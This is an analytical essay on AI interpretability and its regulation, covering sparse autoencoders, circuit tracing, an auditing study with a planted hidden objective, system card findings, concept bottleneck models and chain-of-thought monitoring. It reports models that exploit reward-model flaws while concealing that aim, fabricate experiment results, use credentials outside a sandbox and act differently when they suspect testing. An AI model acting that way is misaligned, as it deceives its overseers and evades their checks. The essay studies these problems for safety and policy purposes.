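The claimant still needs something shorter than the full log. In the Austrian case, the Court rejected a detailed description of every step, which suggests that hundreds of log entries wouldn't count as an explanation. The city could give her a brief account that identifies the records the agent relied on, and keep the full log so an authority can check the account.

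Article 14's override and stop button also work poorly for agents. Stopping an agent doesn't undo an email or payment it has already sent, so a person needs to approve such actions in advance. Syed and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who face too many requests stop examining them. The city could reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. It should also log how long each approval took, because an official who approves 300 refusals at two seconds each isn't really overseeing the agent.

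## Inspecting the inside of frontier models before release

None of the European duties requires the developer of a large language model to examine its internal workings before selling it. A government could require this, but the requirement would be only as useful as the available methods, and researchers disagree about how much those methods reveal.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

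A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, small units that each output a number called an activation. Researchers who tried to read models by finding out what each neuron responds to kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand.

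The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. It does this by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* compares this to a network simulating a much bigger one. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts. Paris raises the first neuron by 1, cooking raises the second by 1, and rabbits raise both by 0.7. If both neurons are at 1.4, the text could be about Paris and cooking, each at strength 1.4, or about rabbits at strength 2.

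A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Researchers build and use one as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. An encoder turns each set of activations into a much longer list of "features", each with a strength of zero or more.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up a fixed pattern for each feature, multiplied by its strength.
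4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this total as small as possible: **squared error in rebuilding the activations + λ × sum of the feature strengths**.
5. The researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and give it a label.

The constant λ sets the penalty for using features, much as it set the penalty for an extra rule in CORELS. In the example, both readings rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 2.8λ for Paris and cooking and only 2λ for rabbits, so training favours rabbits. The rabbit reading is a good guess if most texts involve few concepts at once, but it is wrong for a text about cooking in Paris.

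Anthropic's 2023 study split the 512 neurons of a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features. The company later did the same with Claude, its main model, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that boosting this feature made Claude bring up the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant. This kind of intervention is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

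### Tracing a rhyme

Features show which concepts are active, but not how the model gets from one to another. In 2025 Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which follows those steps for a single prompt. The researchers replace part of the network with a more readable substitute that is built from features and gives roughly the same outputs. They run the prompt through it, calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later ones, and discard the connections that barely affect the next word. The remaining connections form a diagram of the path from input to output, known as a circuit.

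In one test, the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". TIME reports that features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit", were already active at the break between the lines. The researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. Two experiments showed that the early features helped determine the rest of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

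Nobody could have discovered this about how the model works just by reading the poem. But Anthropic's researchers said that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to understand. A circuit also explains only one output, so an inspector can't learn from it what the model will do with other prompts.

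### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested whether inspection can find something that matters for safety. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. It also exploited the others, so it had acquired a general objective of writing whatever it had learned would score well. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this objective.

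Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its training data and weights (the numbers set during training) all found the objective, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not find it.

The result is good evidence that outsiders need more than chat access, although only one team was in the restricted condition, so its failure could partly be bad luck. The result is weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tried to provoke the model into odd behaviour and searched its training data, which contained documents describing the flaws. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might not contain such documents.

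### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) explains that the company looks inside the model as well as testing its behaviour because a sufficiently clever model could hide information about its intentions or abilities.

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at a given token into an ordinary English description. The company started with transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as worrying. An investigator program built on Claude read each transcript alongside the descriptions and looked for places where the two differed. Claude then sorted the findings into groups, which people reviewed.

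In one transcript, the model was asked to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. It reported that its second version won decisively "in my runs", but it couldn't run code. Descriptions of the model's internals at those words described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". This suggests that the model internally represented the result as invented, and that the false report wasn't simple confusion.

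Another transcript simulated months of conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model replied well and kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, yet the descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". A tester who read only the replies would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

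Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what the developer intended. But the activations came from an early version of the model, not the released one. Because the investigator mostly examined transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, the analysis was better suited to explaining known problems than to finding unknown ones. The descriptions are post-hoc explanations that may not be faithful, and the card's account of the analysis gives no error rate for them.

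The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November, includes a measure of test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic scored each transcript from its automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, another recent Claude model.

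This affects how much anyone should trust the other tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of this drop could be because the model behaves better only when it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's suspicions of being tested make its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

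In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. One way to find out is to suppress the internal signs of test awareness and run the test again. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Internal analysis so far plays a supporting role in decisions about release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for believing that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The first three are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the details of how the company trained the current models. The fourth is the alignment assessment, which combines internal analysis with many tests of behaviour. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Mythos 5.2's greater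 abilities weakened this fourth ground, but Anthropic kept its conclusion because it considered the other arguments sufficient.

### Where simpler methods win

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders before it tested them on a practical task. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the autoencoders with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe is one of the simplest tools available. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. Training sets the weights using examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

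The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only the best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them well, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

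Other researchers got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

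AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests ways of steering a model, or changing its behaviour in a chosen way, such as making it mention a particular subject. Orgad and colleagues cite its finding that prompting and fine-tuning (further training on examples) often work better than interpretability methods. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, asking the model in a prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while sparse autoencoders scored less than 0.2.

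A developer that wants to block harmful prompts or change a model's tone therefore has little reason to use a sparse autoencoder, and a regulator has no reason to demand one. But a linear probe also reads the model's internals, so DeepMind's result is a success for one kind of inspection. Probes are limited because they need labelled examples of the thing to detect, which are easy to collect for harmful prompts but very hard to collect for a hidden objective that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to help with that problem. The 9% figure therefore seems to me more damaging than the finding that probes work better, because a tool that misses most of the features in a controlled test is an unreliable way to search for unknown ones.

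### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against mechanistic research

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that failures like these were predictable. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and researchers hope to explain them briefly enough for a person to hold the explanation in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. A summary can describe the main patterns, but it must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

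The AI Frontiers article also reviews the field's record. In one test, saliency maps, a kind of heat map, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in an early language model appeared to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a second dataset. DeepMind spent months studying how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the resulting explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

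Hendrycks and Hiscott would put less money into studying neurons and circuits and more into representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons at once. A researcher might find the pattern that goes with honest answers and strengthen it, without knowing how each neuron contributes. Their critique is partly a dispute over how to study a model's internals, and Hendrycks helped develop the approach they recommend. The AxBench results are a problem for both sides, because prompting also beat the kind of methods Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer.

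Their point about size resembles Rao's proof that an explanation simpler than a model must be wrong somewhere. It is a strong objection to any plan to understand a whole frontier model. It matters less for narrower questions, such as whether the model's internals register that it is being tested, because these can have short answers even if the model has no short description. The objection matters again when an inspector wants to know whether a model will *ever* do something, because the answer then depends on the unusual cases.

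Orgad and colleagues accept that much of the field has had little practical effect, but they propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads someone to take a useful action that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. A paper would do well by this standard if it specified an action precisely, tried it on a large model, and beat ordinary prompting and fine-tuning, and badly if it offered only a vague hope of helping safety. They point out that current incentives don't encourage this, because journals and conferences accept new methods without any demonstrated use. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

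They also argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. This may be true, but it shows only that interpretability methods are needed, not that they work. The effect of the Mythos 5.1 analysis on decisions appears modest. It supported Anthropic's conclusion that there was no serious problem, but it is hard to tell whether the company would have decided differently without it.

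### Neurons turn out to be more readable

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it detects a V shape that both share. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron starts responding to related things as well. One language neuron, for example, responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself".

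Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His preliminary audit covered Qwen3-32B, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started interpreted only 1.7% of neurons, but thezvi's *I Can See Everything* warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the model that the 2023 project studied.

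Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests how accurate the descriptions are. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and another model used it to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what a neuron does. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions.

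Researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through neurons, without a sparse autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

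IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as saying that this is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also worries that neurons could be harmful in combination. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless on its own but form part of a dangerous plan when a neuron for socks is also active.

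*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as DeepMind had found with autoencoder features. But steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Comparing a model's neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had planted. An outside inspector would need access to both versions of a model to do the same.

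### What disclosure laws ask for

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed light regulation that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He argued that companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which ones were behaving more responsibly. He opposed making companies inspect their models' internals, because the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

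California and New York have adopted most of this idea, but without interpretability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither law requires developers to say whether they examined the model's internals. Anthropic uses one framework to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but a rival could comply with SB 53 by testing only its models' behaviour.

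SB 53 may slightly discourage inspection. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A company that looks harder for deception is more likely to find something it must report. Requiring companies to disclose whether they looked would reduce this problem, because a company that hadn't looked would have to admit it.

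Recent system cards suggest what such a duty should cover. The company should state which version of the model it examined, since the analysis of Mythos 5.1 used an early one. It should also say how it chose the transcripts, how often the method finds problems that researchers have planted, and whether the findings changed the model or its release. A general instruction to describe the use of interpretability would let a company publish two striking examples and leave out the rest.

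### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

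This solves the access problem that made the fourth team fail in the auditing game, but only for the few who are chosen, and it doesn't guarantee them enough time. METR was one of three outside organisations that tested Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security, and thezvi suspects from the details of METR's findings that it could run few tests. The findings covered what the model could do, such as how far it could automate AI research, and not its internal workings.

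Goodfire's role at OpenAI is the most direct attempt so far to make interpretability part of outside assessment. The company, valued at $1.25 billion in February according to IBTimes UK, has a commercial interest in showing that its methods work. That is a reason to test the methods before relying on them, using models with deliberately planted problems, ideally planted by someone other than Goodfire.

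The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave. The AI assessors have access because the companies agreed to it, and the companies could change the terms. A law could give assessors a right of access and protect their reports without requiring any particular method of inspection.

### What an inspector could certify today

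An inspector can certify that a model contains a particular component, such as a neuron that tracks test awareness, if altering it changes the model's behaviour and someone else can repeat the experiment.

Inspection can also sometimes disprove a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Some developers try to remove it with a form of training called "unlearning", but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead. Inc. Russia reports that they examined 23 model versions that had gone through unlearning. In 14 of them, the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most questions it had previously known, even though the knowledge seemed almost gone on standard tests. Changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons partly restored the knowledge.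 A regulator that relied on the standard tests would have approved models that still contained dangerous knowledge.

Nobody can yet certify that a frontier model contains no dangerous mechanism. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even Cammarata's optimistic estimate leaves roughly 65,000 to 130,000 unexplained cases when positive and negative activations count separately. If a few dozen neurons can make the difference between hidden and usable knowledge, a dangerous mechanism could easily fit among those cases. Even explaining every neuron wouldn't be enough, because of the combinations that worry Nanda. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how superposition can create strong connections between parts of a network that are never active together in practice. An inspector who reads the weights may therefore see what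 looks like a dangerous mechanism where there is none, and has to separate thousands of false leads from real ones.

A more realistic certificate would state how often inspectors find problems that others have planted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the inspection finds three-quarters of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.7% (2.5 ÷ 92.5). That would be useful to know, but three successes in four attempts, as in the auditing game, are far too few to establish a 75% detection rate. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 19%, and a clean result would then lower the chance only to about 8%. Even an inspector who found the planted objective in all 20 models tested could be missing about one in seven.

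These calculations hold only if real hidden objectives are as easy to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are. A certificate would also apply only to the version inspected. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after about ten weeks, so a three-month inspection would have certified a model that had already been replaced.

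## Language models built to be readable

Frontier models are hard to inspect partly because nobody designed them for inspection. Some researchers are therefore changing how they build or train language models, so that less needs explaining afterwards. They have tried removing most of a network's connections, making the network predict words through named concepts, and preserving the readable reasoning that many models already write.

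### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each neuron has thousands of connections, and a weight sets the strength of each one. Even if a neuron has one recognisable function, its effects are very hard to trace through all those connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that OpenAI trained with most of their weights at zero, so most of the connections don't exist.

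The researchers trained these models on Python code in the usual way, by repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve their next-token predictions. After each adjustment, they kept only the largest weights, positive or negative, in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. For example, if they were keeping two weights in a row of 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, the row became 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A later adjustment could bring back a weight that had become useful. They kept every weight at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

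The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it while every other part of the network was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes quotation marks. Python programmers can start a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark, but must end it with the same kind. The model handles this as follows:

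1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, a later attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's value.
3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

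The quotation circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or similar small units) and 9 connections. In general, the models could still do a task when the researchers disabled everything outside its circuit, and did badly when only the circuit was disabled. But the main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so those components may also do other things.

Another circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another list. It estimates the depth of nesting from the average number of opening brackets in the code so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, so the model should close long nested lists with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This circuit was much messier, however, with about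 1,500 connections to the rest of the network. Each of the three circuits that the researchers studied by hand took about a day's work to explain.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse one that matched it would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build frontier models this way. They have also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

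A cheaper option may be to train a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an ordinary one, with translators between the two at each layer. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building counterparts for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, instead of for everything a frontier model does.

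*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work by explaining single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role on their own, which isn't true of ordinary models. The same weight can affect many tasks, so if researchers could explain most weights, they might learn what a model would do in situations nobody had thought to test.

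### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps:

**input → concepts → output**

The model first computes c = φ(x), where x is the input and c is a list of scores for concepts that people have named. It then computes y = ψ(c), where y is the prediction. A model that identifies birds might score a photograph 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.1 for "red wing", then use only these scores to choose a species. If the second step is a weighted sum, people can read it like a points system and correct any concept score that the model got wrong.

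A language model needs a very long list of concepts, because people write about almost everything. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied concept bottlenecks to classifying and generating text. In February 2026, the startup Guide Labs published a much bigger model, with 8 billion parameters (numbers set in training) (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

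Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes how the company used AI to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts, covering both tone and subject matter. In a small blind test, people who were shown a concept's typical words rated AI-written names for it 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for human-written names.

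Steerling gives each possible word a score, which is the sum of three parts:

**score = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder**

The discovered concepts are about 100,000 further patterns that the model learns on its own during training. Each concept adds its activation, multiplied by its weight for a given word, to that word's score. Suppose the model is scoring the word "dose" to fill a gap in a medical note. The concept "medication" has an activation of 0.8 and a weight of 5, so it adds 4 points. If the other named concepts add 1 point, the discovered ones 3 and the remainder 1, the total is 9. Removing "medication" from the sum would reduce the score to exactly 5, so no separate explanation method is needed to estimate its effect.

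Steerling also makes it easier to measure which words in the prompt mattered. It is a diffusion model, which writes by filling in blocks of 64 blanks, so it was trained on text containing blanks. Guide Labs can therefore replace a word with a blank and measure the effect without giving the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on. Lenders have no such neutral value to substitute when they calculate Shapley values.

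The exact sum covers only the last step. It shows which concepts favoured "dose", but not how the rest of the network activated those concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't make the whole model understandable. They report that concepts account for about 89% of the contributions to Steerling's predictions, but this figure includes the discovered concepts, so the share from concepts people defined in advance must be lower.

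Steerling's average benchmark scores, in per cent, are close to those of some older open models and well below those of stronger ones:

| Model | Base version (seven benchmarks) | Instruction-following version (six benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

These gaps don't measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. For a fairer comparison, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer hurts performance slightly and that this effect doesn't grow with scale. I'd be cautious about this, because the layer takes up an unusually large share of the smallest models, with about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter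 model compared with 4% in Steerling. The researchers acknowledge that this probably makes the improvement with size look steeper than it would be for larger models.

### When concepts carry hidden information

A concept's score may carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem researchers call leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. The calculated contribution of "sports" would still be correct, but a reader would not know that gender had affected the output. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) warns that the more a model leaks, the less its overseers can see of its reasoning.

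Leakage is easy to produce because concept scores are usually decimals. Suppose a bank's model gives men 0.82 for "stable job" and gives women with identical careers 0.80. The second step could learn to treat the two scores very differently, and the explanation given to a refused woman would mention only her job. Rounding the scores to yes or no would prevent this, but not all leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information. Seven such answers are enough to distinguish 128 groups of people (2^7).

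Researchers have measured the problem best in image models. The usual test uses 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with a record of the features a person saw in each. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), the best classifier given only these recorded features named the right species 37.5% of the time. The reported accuracy of widely used concept models is above 70%. The records contain mistakes and leave out fine detail, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the models seem to use much more information than their concepts should provide.

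Much of the extra information came from other parts of the picture. When a model had to score each concept from one small patch of the image, the accuracy of species predictions made from those scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, with the usual training labels, the model often scored wing and tail concepts from a patch showing the head. Correcting a wing concept in such a model would change what the model treats as evidence about the head, with unpredictable results.

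Leakage isn't always a fault, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some to be accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leaked information about other concepts from leaked information about the final answer. But a lender that cites "stable job" as its reason for refusing a loan needs to know that the "stable job" score doesn't also reflect the applicant's sex.

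Guide Labs tried to limit leakage by replacing many of Steerling's own concept scores with the correct labels early in training. It also penalised overlap between the named and discovered concepts. Measured overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when the company trained the model to follow instructions. Even low overlap wouldn't rule out leakage, because the concept "sports" could carry information about gender without overlapping with any discovered concept.

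An outside test raises doubts about whether people can use the concepts to correct mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent care. Of 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor, it caught 47 and missed 85. The researchers then changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger. The best setting in the main experiment corrected 17 of the missed cases but caused errors in 25 cases it had got right. Changing random concepts did about as well, correcting 26 cases and causing errors in 29.

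The test put Steerling at a disadvantage, because the version available at the time could continue a text but hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Still, the researchers got better results with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. They shifted its activations along a direction that separated the dangers it caught from those it missed, which corrected 19 of 79 missed cases and made only 4 of 65 correct ones wrong. Steerling's concepts make part of its computation visible, but so far they haven't made its errors easier to correct.

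### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps are already mostly readable, so developers need to keep them that way rather than design a new kind of network. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

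When a language model reasons in words, a person or another model can read the reasoning and look for signs that the model intends to misbehave. This opportunity is fragile because nothing guarantees that future models will reason in words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites Korbak and colleagues for both points and names two threats: developers might change the rewards they use in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, or they might adopt latent reasoning, in which the model passes lists of numbers instead of words from one step to the next.

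The reasoning that a language model writes out, such as an AI agent's reasons for a decision, isn't always the reasoning that produced its answer. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies of this problem and attribute it to ordinary training, which doesn't ensure that the two match. How often they differ probably depends on the task. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything down, so its explanation may play no part in the answer. On a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the text is part of the computation.

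A tester can measure how often a model's written reasoning gives the real cause of its answer by supplying a cause that she controls. Suppose she asks a model 200 multiple-choice questions, then asks them again with a note that a professor favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer on 60 questions and would otherwise have repeated its first answers, the note caused those changes. If the written reasoning mentions the note in only 24 of those 60 cases, it gave the real cause 40% of the time. The result would apply only to that kind of question and influence, so a developer would need to test several kinds of each, including hard problems.

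Some training choices could make the reasoning less useful. If developers reward correct answers and brevity, a model may drift into a shorthand that people can't follow. Rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable could be worse, because the model may learn to write acceptable text without changing what it does. Latent reasoning would remove the text for at least some steps. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that developers may have to intervene during training to keep reasoning readable, or train a second model to translate it. They also need to test what a model can do without written reasoning, since a monitor can't catch a plan that never appears in the text.

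*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two easy-to-apply measures, which any capable language model can use. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer. These measures could reveal when a model's reasoning drifts into shorthand or loses important steps. However, neither shows that the model used the steps it wrote, so developers would still need tests like the one with the professor's note.

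For now, keeping reasoning readable takes developers little extra work, because they already train models to reason in words. If latent reasoning turns out to be faster or more capable, developers who keep reasoning readable will give up that advantage. Readable reasoning provides a much shallower understanding of a model than a sparse circuit does, but it is available today for models far too large to build with sparse weights.

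### What a government could reward

If a government paid developers for scoring well on the obvious measures of interpretability, they could easily do so without making a model more understandable. Guide Labs could raise the share of Steerling's predictions that comes from concepts to 100% by deleting the remainder and relying on the discovered concepts to replace what they can of it. The company rejected this option because performance suffered, but a subsidy tied to that percentage would have rewarded the company for taking it. Circuit size has a similar weakness, since Gao and colleagues regard it as only a proxy for whether people can understand a circuit.

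A better test would be whether changing a named concept has the effect its name implies. Outsiders should choose the concepts, and the developer should have to show that changing them works better than both random changes and, as Orgad and colleagues recommend, a plain request in the prompt. Steerling hasn't clearly passed this test. On a measure that combines how well a text expresses a concept with how well it reads, an early version scored 1.16 out of 2 with prompting and 1.02 when the concepts were changed directly. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised the score for direct changes to 1.15.

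Rewarding a published model is simpler, because officials don't need to decide how interpretable it is. They only need to check that the weights are available and that the model performs as described. Publication has already produced useful evidence. OpenAI released its sparse models, and other researchers used one to study individual weights. Basu and colleagues reported their discouraging results in March 2026, the month after Guide Labs released Steerling. A government could also require a developer to publish a second model, trained on the same data with the same computing power but without the interpretable design. Anyone could then measure how much the interpretable design reduces performance, which Guide Labs has so far had to extrapolate from smaller models.

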